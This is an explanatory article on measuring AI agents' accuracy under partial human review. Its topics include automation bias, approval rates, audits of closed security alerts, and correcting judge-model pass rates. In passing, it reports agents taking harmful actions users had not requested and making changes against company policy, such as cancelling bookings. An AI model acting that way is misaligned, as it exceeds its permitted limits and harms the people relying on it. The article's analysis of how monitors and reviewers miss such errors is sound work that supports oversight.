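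The table shows how often the analysts gave the same answer as the agent, although the Control group never saw the agent's answer:

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 |

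Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, and notes that the Aware group spent 53% more time than the Control group on malicious emails. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict. The six-point difference therefore has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The Control group also judged nearly half of the wrongly flagged emails malicious without any prompting, so the agent's wrong verdict often matched what an analyst would have thought anyway.

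The order of the emails may explain part of the 29-point difference for wrong "not malicious" verdicts. In the Aware group, the planted attack came among 20 emails that were otherwise harmless, whereas the Control group saw it at a random point in the queue. Data from the Blind group could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's comparison of errors covers only the other two groups.

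Microsoft's product already resolves emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts, and Bono argues that the trial supports this. Asking analysts to check a "not malicious" verdict takes time and adds little protection if they will probably agree with it anyway. When analysts reviewed only the emails the agent had judged malicious, they found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the Control group. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. Using the agent's error rates in the trial's queues reduces the gain to about fivefold, and also using those queues' higher share of malicious emails (20%) reduces it to about threefold.

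The same result also means that an analyst's agreement is poor evidence that the agent was right, so approvals are misleading as a measure of the agent's accuracy. Checking "not malicious" verdicts still has some value for catching attacks, because the Aware group caught 54% of the planted attacks and a team that never looks at those verdicts would catch none. Whether that is worth the time depends on how many emails people must read to find one attack.

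Suppose reviewers with the Aware group's error rates checked all 9,500 closures in the running example. They would reject about 11 of the 20 wrong closures and approve the other 9. A team that treated every approved closure as correct would calculate the agent's miss rate as 11 / 191, or about 6%, instead of 10%. The approval rate would be 85.9%. If a new version of the agent missed 40 attacks instead of 20, the approval rate would fall only to 85.8%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

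### How strongly people follow a suggestion

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. According to the report, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

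Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a real product.

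The design of the approval screen can also affect how often people accept wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark the error. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a helpdesk lets staff approve an assignment with one click but makes them write a reason for rejecting it, the approval rate will probably rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

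People can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An approval rate can therefore understate an agent's precision as well as overstate it. In security centres, the worry is mostly about overstating it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews and other qualitative work with 25 practitioners, found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern. This finding doesn't show how often over-reliance happens, so a team has to measure it in its own reviewers.

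### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows before it runs a command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

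Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automatic permission checker, which the company calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the checker let through. Going by the published counts, neither blocked the other 110. Requiring approval from both the checker and a tester would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the checker alone.

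Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures have clear limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. People might read more carefully when a command could delete their own company's database. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. The comparison covers only recall and does not include how many harmless commands the testers and the checker would have blocked.

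Evidence from real use also favors the automatic checker, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how testers performed, this will help only if those reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

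### What an approval rate measures

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Neither rate measures how often the agent was right. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve commands without reading them, though it notes that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful reviewers would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely, but a user may also reject a good plan because they want something different.

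The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that users are no longer asked about, so it covers only those for which users still want prompts or haven't bothered to turn them off. According to the same figures, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

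PagerDuty tracks a stricter measure for code, the "changeless approval rate", which is the share of an agent's code changes that people approve without asking for revisions. The company plans to use this rate as one condition for no longer requiring approval for a group of changes, but warns that people may have approved a change because it was excellent or because they didn't really check it. It also expects its first results to look too good, because early adopters are more likely to believe in the system and forgive its mistakes. Once a group of changes no longer needs approval, its approval data starts to disappear.

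Reviewers can wrongly approve work even when they make an effort to check it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks, although they did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71.

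Much of that extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. In 35 of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't reliably reveal their mistakes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks were short, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about code review in general. The overconfidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to check again.

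### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic, which sells search and security software, uses its own AI agents to triage alerts in its security centre. It reports that "AI verdict correctness" rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the agents instructions written for each detection rule, personnel data about the user, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days.

Elastic calculates correctness by comparing the agent's verdict with the closure reason the analyst chooses. But the analyst can see the agent's verdict in the case and in Slack. This was less of a problem when correctness was 60%, because analysts had stopped reading the agent's summaries, so their closure reasons were nearly as independent as in shadow mode. Now analysts look over the summary and can often close the case immediately, which is much closer to approval mode. Some of the rise in correctness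 may therefore come from analysts paying more attention to the agent.

The interface also makes agreement easier. One click on a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, and the same could happen here. Elastic added the button after the other changes and doesn't say how much of the rise came before it.

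Mistakes can also feed back into the agent, because it is instructed to treat analysts' closure reasons as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the agent will treat it as a confirmed precedent when a similar alert arrives, and may repeat the mistake. If the analyst accepts that verdict too, measured correctness goes up. Sophos avoided a similar loop by leaving out alerts its own model had closed.

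A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If analysts accept every correct verdict:

measured correctness = true correctness + (1 − true correctness) × share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept

If analysts accept no wrong verdicts, the measured 92% correctness is accurate. If they accept 46% of them, as analysts did with wrong "not malicious" verdicts in Microsoft's trial, true correctness is about 85%. If they accept 60%, it is 80%. We don't know what share of wrong verdicts Elastic's analysts accept, and it could be much lower.

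The 92% also combines all verdicts, so it does not show how many attacks the agent missed. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 alerts false positives would be right about 48 of them, or 96%, and wrong about the other two, which may be the ones that matter.

The agent probably did improve, since a rule's instructions and history are useful evidence about a new alert. Analysts, who used to ignore its summaries, now find them helpful enough to use. But the figures don't show how much of the 32-point rise comes from improvement, and they can't justify closing alerts without an analyst. Hiding the verdict and the button for a random share of cases would help to measure the improvement.

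### Testing the reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many ways to keep human review effective. It is a position paper and does not test how well these methods work together, but several of them would also improve the measurements described above.

For a random one in 20 alerts, the software could withhold the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. In the running example, that would be 500 alerts a month. The software has to hide everything that reveals the verdict, including the order of the queue and messages in other apps. The team can then compare how often analysts agree with the agent when they see its answer and when they don't.

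Only part of the difference between the two rates is error. In Microsoft's trial, seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts right more often about harmless emails but wrong more often about the planted attacks. Someone therefore has to establish the right answer when the analyst and the agent disagree. Some of the cases where they agree also need checking, because both may have missed the same attack.

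*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately making an AI system's output worse to see whether people still follow it. For alerts, the team could plant an error by taking a known attack, attaching a wrong "harmless" verdict with a plausible explanation, and putting it in the approval queue. The software must make sure that approving the planted verdict has no real effect, as it did in Anthropic's study.

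The right benchmark is what reviewers catch unaided. Without any AI, analysts in Microsoft's trial missed 17% of the emails used as planted attacks, so even a completely independent reviewer would catch only about 83%. A team can measure its own benchmark by giving some reviewers the same cases without the agent's verdict.

Forensic laboratories have experience with blind tests. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and that ordinary proficiency tests do not look like routine casework. Both can inflate measured accuracy. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center puts mock cases into its normal workflow in six areas, from toxicology to fingerprints. Before starting, the center studied how evidence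 reaches each area so that the mock cases would look real.

Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert for a while. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second group was small, so the effect is uncertain. To be safe, if a team tells reviewers immediately that they missed a planted error, it should exclude those reviewers' next few cases from its measurements.

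**Review time and edits are worth recording.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. If someone approves a long investigation after two seconds, they can't have read it. A long review is weaker evidence that they did, because they may have been away from the screen. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code.

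For drafts and code, the team should also save the agent's version and the final version, and note what changed. Counting edited words isn't enough, because a corrected account number matters more than a rewritten greeting.

Tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know that short reviews count against them may also just wait before clicking. Using the data to find approvals that need another look is safer than setting a minimum review time.

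**A second reviewer should recheck some approvals.** These should include a random sample of all approvals, not just suspiciously quick ones, because careful reviewers also miss errors. As in any expert review, the second reviewer should not see either of the earlier answers. Otherwise, the reviewers' agreement may overstate the quality of the labels, as Beck and colleagues warn about people who check the same AI suggestions.

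It also matters who rechecks the decisions. An engineer who built the agent, or a manager who promised it would save money, has a reason to find that the first approval was right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving the AI's output should be responsible for overseeing it.

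## Estimating error rates when most cases go unchecked

In the running example, analysts investigate all 500 alerts that the agent escalates and find 180 real attacks, so measuring the precision of "escalate" (36%) takes no extra work. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on how many attacks are among the 9,500 alerts the agent closed, which nobody opens. If a customer reported one of the 20 missed attacks, the team would know of 181 attacks and might estimate recall at 99% (180/181), when it is really 90% (180/200).

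Error rates become harder to estimate as an agent gets more freedom, because people stop reviewing its actions. PagerDuty therefore plans to have people check a sample of the code changes that agents merge on their own. It also suggests periodically returning a group of changes to full review and comparing the results.

### Decisions that hide their own results

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in courts, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will come back for a hearing only if a judge releases them. The labels are called selective because the judge's decision determines which cases receive one. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a program that predicts well for them may predict badly for those judges kept in jail.

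*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer granted a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), using labeled cases to fill in for similar unlabeled ones gives a single reliable figure only under two conditions. Among cases that look alike in the records, whether a case got a label must be unrelated to its correct answer, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being labeled. If the decision makers also used information that nobody recorded, the data may support only a range. An agent's closures fail the second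 condition completely because none of them gets a label. Without an audit, the 9,500 closures could contain anywhere from 0 to 9,500 attacks, so recall could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard adjustments often fail even when no information is hidden. They propose relying on experts' decisions where experts consistently agree. That would be risky for alerts. Analysts may all close a certain kind of alert because none of them has ever investigated one.

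A team can still compare the agent with its analysts without knowing the recall of either, because attacks that both missed add equally to each side's total of missed attacks. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on comparing people's decisions with those an AI would have made. The comparison is uncertain only in cases where the people's decision hid the outcome and the AI would have decided differently. In the running example's shadow test, these are the 350 alerts that the agent escalated and the analysts closed. The analysts caught 10 attacks that the agent missed, so once an expert has found the 30 attacks among the 350 alerts, the team knows that the agent misses 20 fewer attacks than the analysts do.

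Unlike a refused loan, a closed alert can still be investigated, so medical testing is a closer parallel. Doctors usually do a biopsy only when a scan looks abnormal, so a study that counts only patients who had a biopsy will suffer from verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent all 400, so their 5 cancers represent 50. Similarly, the 50 cancers found among patients with abnormal scans represent about 67 among all 100. The corrected recall is 67 / 117, or 57%.

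This correction assumes that the 40 were typical of everyone with a normal scan. A random sample of closed alerts is typical of closed alerts in general, unlike the ones an analyst reopens on a hunch.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also warns against using a weaker reference test for negative results. In a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of later evidence of a clot. A security team does the same thing if it investigates escalated alerts but assumes closed ones were harmless because no incident followed. Researchers often make mistakes of this kind. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

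### An audit of 500 closed alerts

Suppose experts investigate a random sample of 500 of the 9,500 closures and find one attack. Each sampled closure represents 19 closures, so the team estimates 19 missed attacks and a recall of 180 / 199, or about 90%. The true number of missed attacks is 20, so the estimate is almost exactly right, but the team was lucky. The table shows the results such an audit could produce.

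| Attacks found in the sample | Estimated missed attacks | Estimated recall | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 34% |
| 1 | 19 | 90% | 38% |
| 2 | 38 | 83% | 20% |
| 3 | 57 | 76% | 7% |

A third of these audits would find no attacks, making it look as if the agent never misses one. The team therefore needs a range as well as an estimate. If an audit finds one attack in 500 closures, the usual exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 1.11% for the share of attacks among all closures. That is about 1 to 106 missed attacks, which means recall is between 63% and nearly 100%.

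The same audit measures the precision of "close" quite well. Of the 500 alerts checked, 499 were harmless, which gives a precision of 99.8%, with an interval from 98.9% to nearly 100%. One percentage point of uncertainty is about 95 alerts, which is small relative to 9,500 closures but large relative to a total of 200 attacks.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test had 435 participants and reported a corrected recall of 100%, because nobody who tested negative and had the definitive examination turned out to have the disease. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%. A study of heart scans with 14,273 participants found 32 missed cases and reported a recall of 65%. With 25 missed cases the recall would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The reliability of a recall estimate therefore depends more on how many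 misses an audit finds than on how many cases it checks. The next section uses this to work out how large a sample should be.

Reviewer errors can badly distort an audit, just as they can a full review. If experts mislabeled 0.5% of harmless alerts as attacks, the estimated number of missed attacks would rise from 19 to about 66. Rechecking the apparent misses fixes this, but it will not catch attacks that the auditors overlook, which make recall look too high.

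### Checking doubtful alerts more often

An audit will find more missed attacks if the team concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose it classes 500 closures as doubtful, perhaps because the agent's searches found nothing or because the alert concerned an administrator's account. Suppose also that these contain 15 of the 20 missed attacks, and the other 9,000 closures contain 5. Reviewing all the doubtful closures would find 15 attacks, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. The organisation can then respond to those attacks, and the agent's developers can study what went wrong.

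If the team reviews only the doubtful alerts, it learns only that recall is at most 180 / 195, or 92%. If it also reviews a random 500 of the other 9,000 alerts, it has a 75% chance of finding none of the 5 attacks among those 9,000. In that case, the 95% interval for the number of attacks in that group runs from 0 to 67, which puts recall between 69% and 92%. All of that uncertainty comes from the 9,000, because experts have already checked every doubtful alert.

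A simple random sample of 1,000 closures would take the same amount of work. It would typically find two attacks and give a range of 72% to 99% for recall. Splitting the closures therefore does little to narrow the range, but it lets the organisation respond to 15 attacks instead of two.

When some alerts are more likely to be picked than others, each miss has to be weighted by the number of alerts it represents:

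estimated missed attacks = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the misses found

Here πᵢ is the probability that the audit picks alert i. Suppose the team can do only 500 reviews and picks 250 alerts from each group. A doubtful alert has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 2, while an ordinary closure has a probability of 1/36 and a weight of 36. If experts find seven attacks among the doubtful alerts and none among the ordinary closures, the estimate is 14 missed attacks and recall is 93%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 7 / 500 × 9,500, or 133 missed attacks, and recall would be 58%.

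The ordinary closures cause so much uncertainty because each one checked carries a large weight. In about one audit in eight, experts would find at least one attack in this sample. A single attack would add 36 to the estimated number of missed attacks and reduce estimated recall from 93% to 78%.

The formula works only if every closed alert has some chance of being sampled. For example, if the team never samples closures from a supposedly safe detection rule, weighting the other samples can't account for any attacks among those closures.

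### What seeded cases add

Seeded cases let evaluators measure recall without searching for rare attacks. If the agent escalates 45 of 50 planted attacks, the 95% interval for its recall on them is 78% to 97%, much narrower than the range from auditing 500 closures.

However, the interval applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Suppose 160 of the 200 real attacks are noisy, and the agent catches 156 of them. The other 40 are quiet, and it catches 24, so overall recall is 90%. If only one in 20 of the planted attacks is quiet, recall on the planted attacks will be about 96%. Planting more attacks in the same mix would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 96%.

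The team could correct for this if it knew what share of real attacks are quiet. But people and agents tend to miss quiet attacks, so records probably include too few of them. Staff can also stage only the attacks they think of. Real attacks that somebody once overlooked make better test cases, with the names, addresses and times changed.

A bad result on seeded cases is more informative than a good one. An agent that misses a third of the attacks its own organisation staged isn't ready to close alerts alone. Even if it catches all of them, the team still needs a random audit to look for kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

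### Correcting a judge model's pass rate

Experts have limited time, so many teams use a judge model to grade the agent's actions. The judge can grade all 10,000 actions overnight, but it makes mistakes. Google distinguishes observed precision from true precision, and the difference comes from imperfect labels like these. A team can correct for this difference if experts also label some of the actions.

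Suppose the judge passes 96% of an agent's actions. By comparing its verdicts with the experts' labels, the team finds that it passes 99% of the right actions and 60% of the wrong ones. If t is the true share of right actions, then:

0.96 = 0.99 × t + 0.60 × (1 − t)

Solving this gives t = 0.36 / 0.39, or about 92%. The error rate is therefore 7.7%, nearly double the 4% that the judge's pass rate suggested. More generally, if the judge passes a share p of all actions, a of the right ones and w of the wrong ones:

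t = (p − w) / (a − w)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Lee and colleagues also show that a judge's pass rate can be lower than the true share of correct actions. This happens when nearly all the actions are correct, because the judge then has many chances to fail a correct action and few to pass a wrong one. For the judge above, the pass rate is too low when more than 98.4% of actions are correct and too high when fewer are.

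The running example's closures are in the second range. This judge would pass only 98.9% of them, although 99.8% are right. With the exact values of a and w, the correction recovers the 20 missed attacks. If the team took a to be 99.1% instead of 99%, it would estimate 44 missed attacks. If it took a to be 98.9%, it would estimate a correctness above 100%, which is impossible. No team could measure a that precisely, so the corrected score is useless for counting rare misses.

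The judge could still help find missed attacks. It would mark about 103 of the 9,500 closures as wrong, including 8 missed attacks. The team could add these 103 to its doubtful alerts.

### Combining judge and expert labels

Prediction-powered inference also uses many judge labels and a few expert ones, but it doesn't need separate error rates for right and wrong actions. The team draws a random sample, has experts label it, and measures how much too generous the judge was there. It then subtracts that amount from the judge's pass rate on the remaining actions:

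estimate = judge's pass rate on the rest − (judge's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 96% of 9,500 actions. In a random sample of 500 others, it passes 485 (97%) and the experts pass 465 (93%). The judge's pass rate in the sample is four points too high, so we subtract four points from 96% and estimate that the experts would pass 92% of the 9,500.

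*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method gives less variable results than Rogan–Gladen. It also examines PPI++, a refinement that relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. The next table applies the published variance formulas to the judge in the example, with 500 expert labels and 9,500 judge labels.

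| Method | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 |

Rogan–Gladen would give the team a worse estimate than the experts' pass rate alone. With prediction-powered inference, the 9,500 judge labels improve the estimate only as much as about 130 extra expert labels would. A better judge would help more. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

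One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that old expert labels stay valid if the agent's mistakes change in number but not in kind. The table below shows what happens if the team keeps using this month's calibration after the agent gets worse.

| Situation | True correctness | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month | 92.3% | 96.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
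| More mistakes of the same kinds | 80.0% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| New mistakes, 80% of which the judge passes | 85.0% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

In the last row, an update to the agent replaced clumsy errors with plausible ones. Its error rate doubled, but both corrected scores rose slightly. The team can avoid such misleading scores by having experts label a new random sample after every change to the agent or the judge.

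*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this problem. It measures a judge by Youden's J, which is a − w in the notation above. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Comparing the two models with the same calibration for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

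The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows with 1 / J², so halving J doubles the margin of error. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.39.

If a team knows a judge's error rates only roughly, it can report a range for true correctness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the example, if the judge passes between 50% and 70% of wrong actions, true correctness is between 90% and 94%.

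### How well judges grade agents' actions

Some judges are much worse than the one in the example. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes of agents handling requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with a reference answer, passed 53% of the episodes. A GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcripts without the reference answers passed 96%.

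The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of those that the benchmark passed. Its J was therefore about 0.06, too low for a useful Rogan–Gladen correction. If the team's estimate of how often the judge passed failed episodes were off by one percentage point, the corrected score could be anywhere from 45% to 60%.

Running the judge twice would not have revealed the problem, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, and a consistent judge repeats its mistakes.

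The benchmark's scoring isn't perfect either, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They sampled episodes at different rates depending on the pattern of disagreement and weighted the results, as in the audit above. The benchmark agreed with them on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in about 82% of episodes, and the judge did in 58%. When the judge was wrong, it had nearly always passed an episode that should have failed. The labels are limited because both annotators worked for the same organisation and often disagreed about whether an agent had followed company policy.

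In 11 of these episodes, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The judge passed all 11, even when it also had the policy document, and passed 10 when it had the full transcripts instead of shortened ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. With the policy document, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

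A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It checked whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. Someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule doesn't check whether the change was the right one. It therefore passed 25 labelled episodes in which the agent made a needed change, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would take little compute to run alongside a judge.

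Judges did much better in other tests. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that use phones, reported 97% agreement on whether a task had succeeded, based on 100 runs. Both judges worked from detailed written criteria, whereas Im's had to decide from a transcript whether the episode as a whole had gone well. That may explain much of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

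*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the judge's model and method. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before they discussed their differences. A simple judge that looked at 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones. On runs that nearly all the methods got wrong, one model tended to fail successful runs and another to pass failed ones. Switching between these models could therefore change the same agent's score.

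### When the judge and the agent share blind spots

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent closes an alert because it misread a log, a judge built on a similar model will often misread the log the same way and approve the closure.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model used its own answers as the key to grade another, it overrated models less accurate than itself. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and graded model against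 true labels.

Adding a second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge, from different vendors, and found that they tended to be wrong on the same cases. If two judges both pass an action, that is weaker evidence that the action is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

In the running example, the agent and the analysts would both miss about 4 of the 200 attacks if they made their mistakes independently, but they both missed 10. A team that assumed independence could estimate the total number of attacks from the overlap, as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. The agent caught 180, the analysts caught 160 and both caught 150, so the estimate would be 180 × 160 / 150, or 192 attacks. The agent would appear to have missed 12 attacks instead of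 20.

Google isolates the agent that writes code from the agents that write its tests or review it. This stops the reviewer from following the coding agent's reasoning, but it can't remove errors that both models make on their own. When Google's outage agent fails, its judge writes a critique and files a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. If the judge is wrong and engineers follow the plan, the agent may learn to make the mistakes the judge approves of.

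Neither correction requires the judge to be independent of the agent, as long as experts label a random sample of the agent's own actions. Shared blind spots then raise the measured value of w. But the correction can miss them if the team measures w on something else, such as planted errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by damaging correct agent runs in nine ways, and lists failures to look for, such as not noticing an invented tool or a wrong value passed to a real one. This is useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own. Suppose the judge in the example passes only 10% of planted errors but 60% of the agent's real ones. Correcting with the 10% figure would raise the score from 96% to 96.6%, although true correctness is 92.3%.

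The experts also must not see the judge's verdicts. If they saw the verdicts and agreed with half of the judge's wrong passes, prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 94.6%. If they agreed with all of the wrong passes, the estimate would exceed the judge's own 96%, because the only errors left to correct would be the right actions that the judge had failed.

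## How many cases are enough

Suppose experts check 50 of an agent's actions and find no mistakes. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would make no mistakes in about one such test in 13, so the result can't rule out an error rate of 5%. Yet common advice is to assemble only 10 to 50 cases, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). A well-chosen set of that size can reveal an agent's typical failures but is too small to show that failures are rare.

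### The zero-error rule

If an agent's error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a team needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so the team needs 299 cases without an error. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives the approximate limit on the error rate, so 300 cases give a limit of about 1%.

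A good agent can easily fail under this rule. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases, and so failing the test. If the team allows one error, it needs 473 cases to show the same 1% limit, but the good agent passes 92% of the time. With two errors allowed, the test takes 628 cases and the good agent passes 97% of the time. The team has to choose the number of allowed errors before testing starts.

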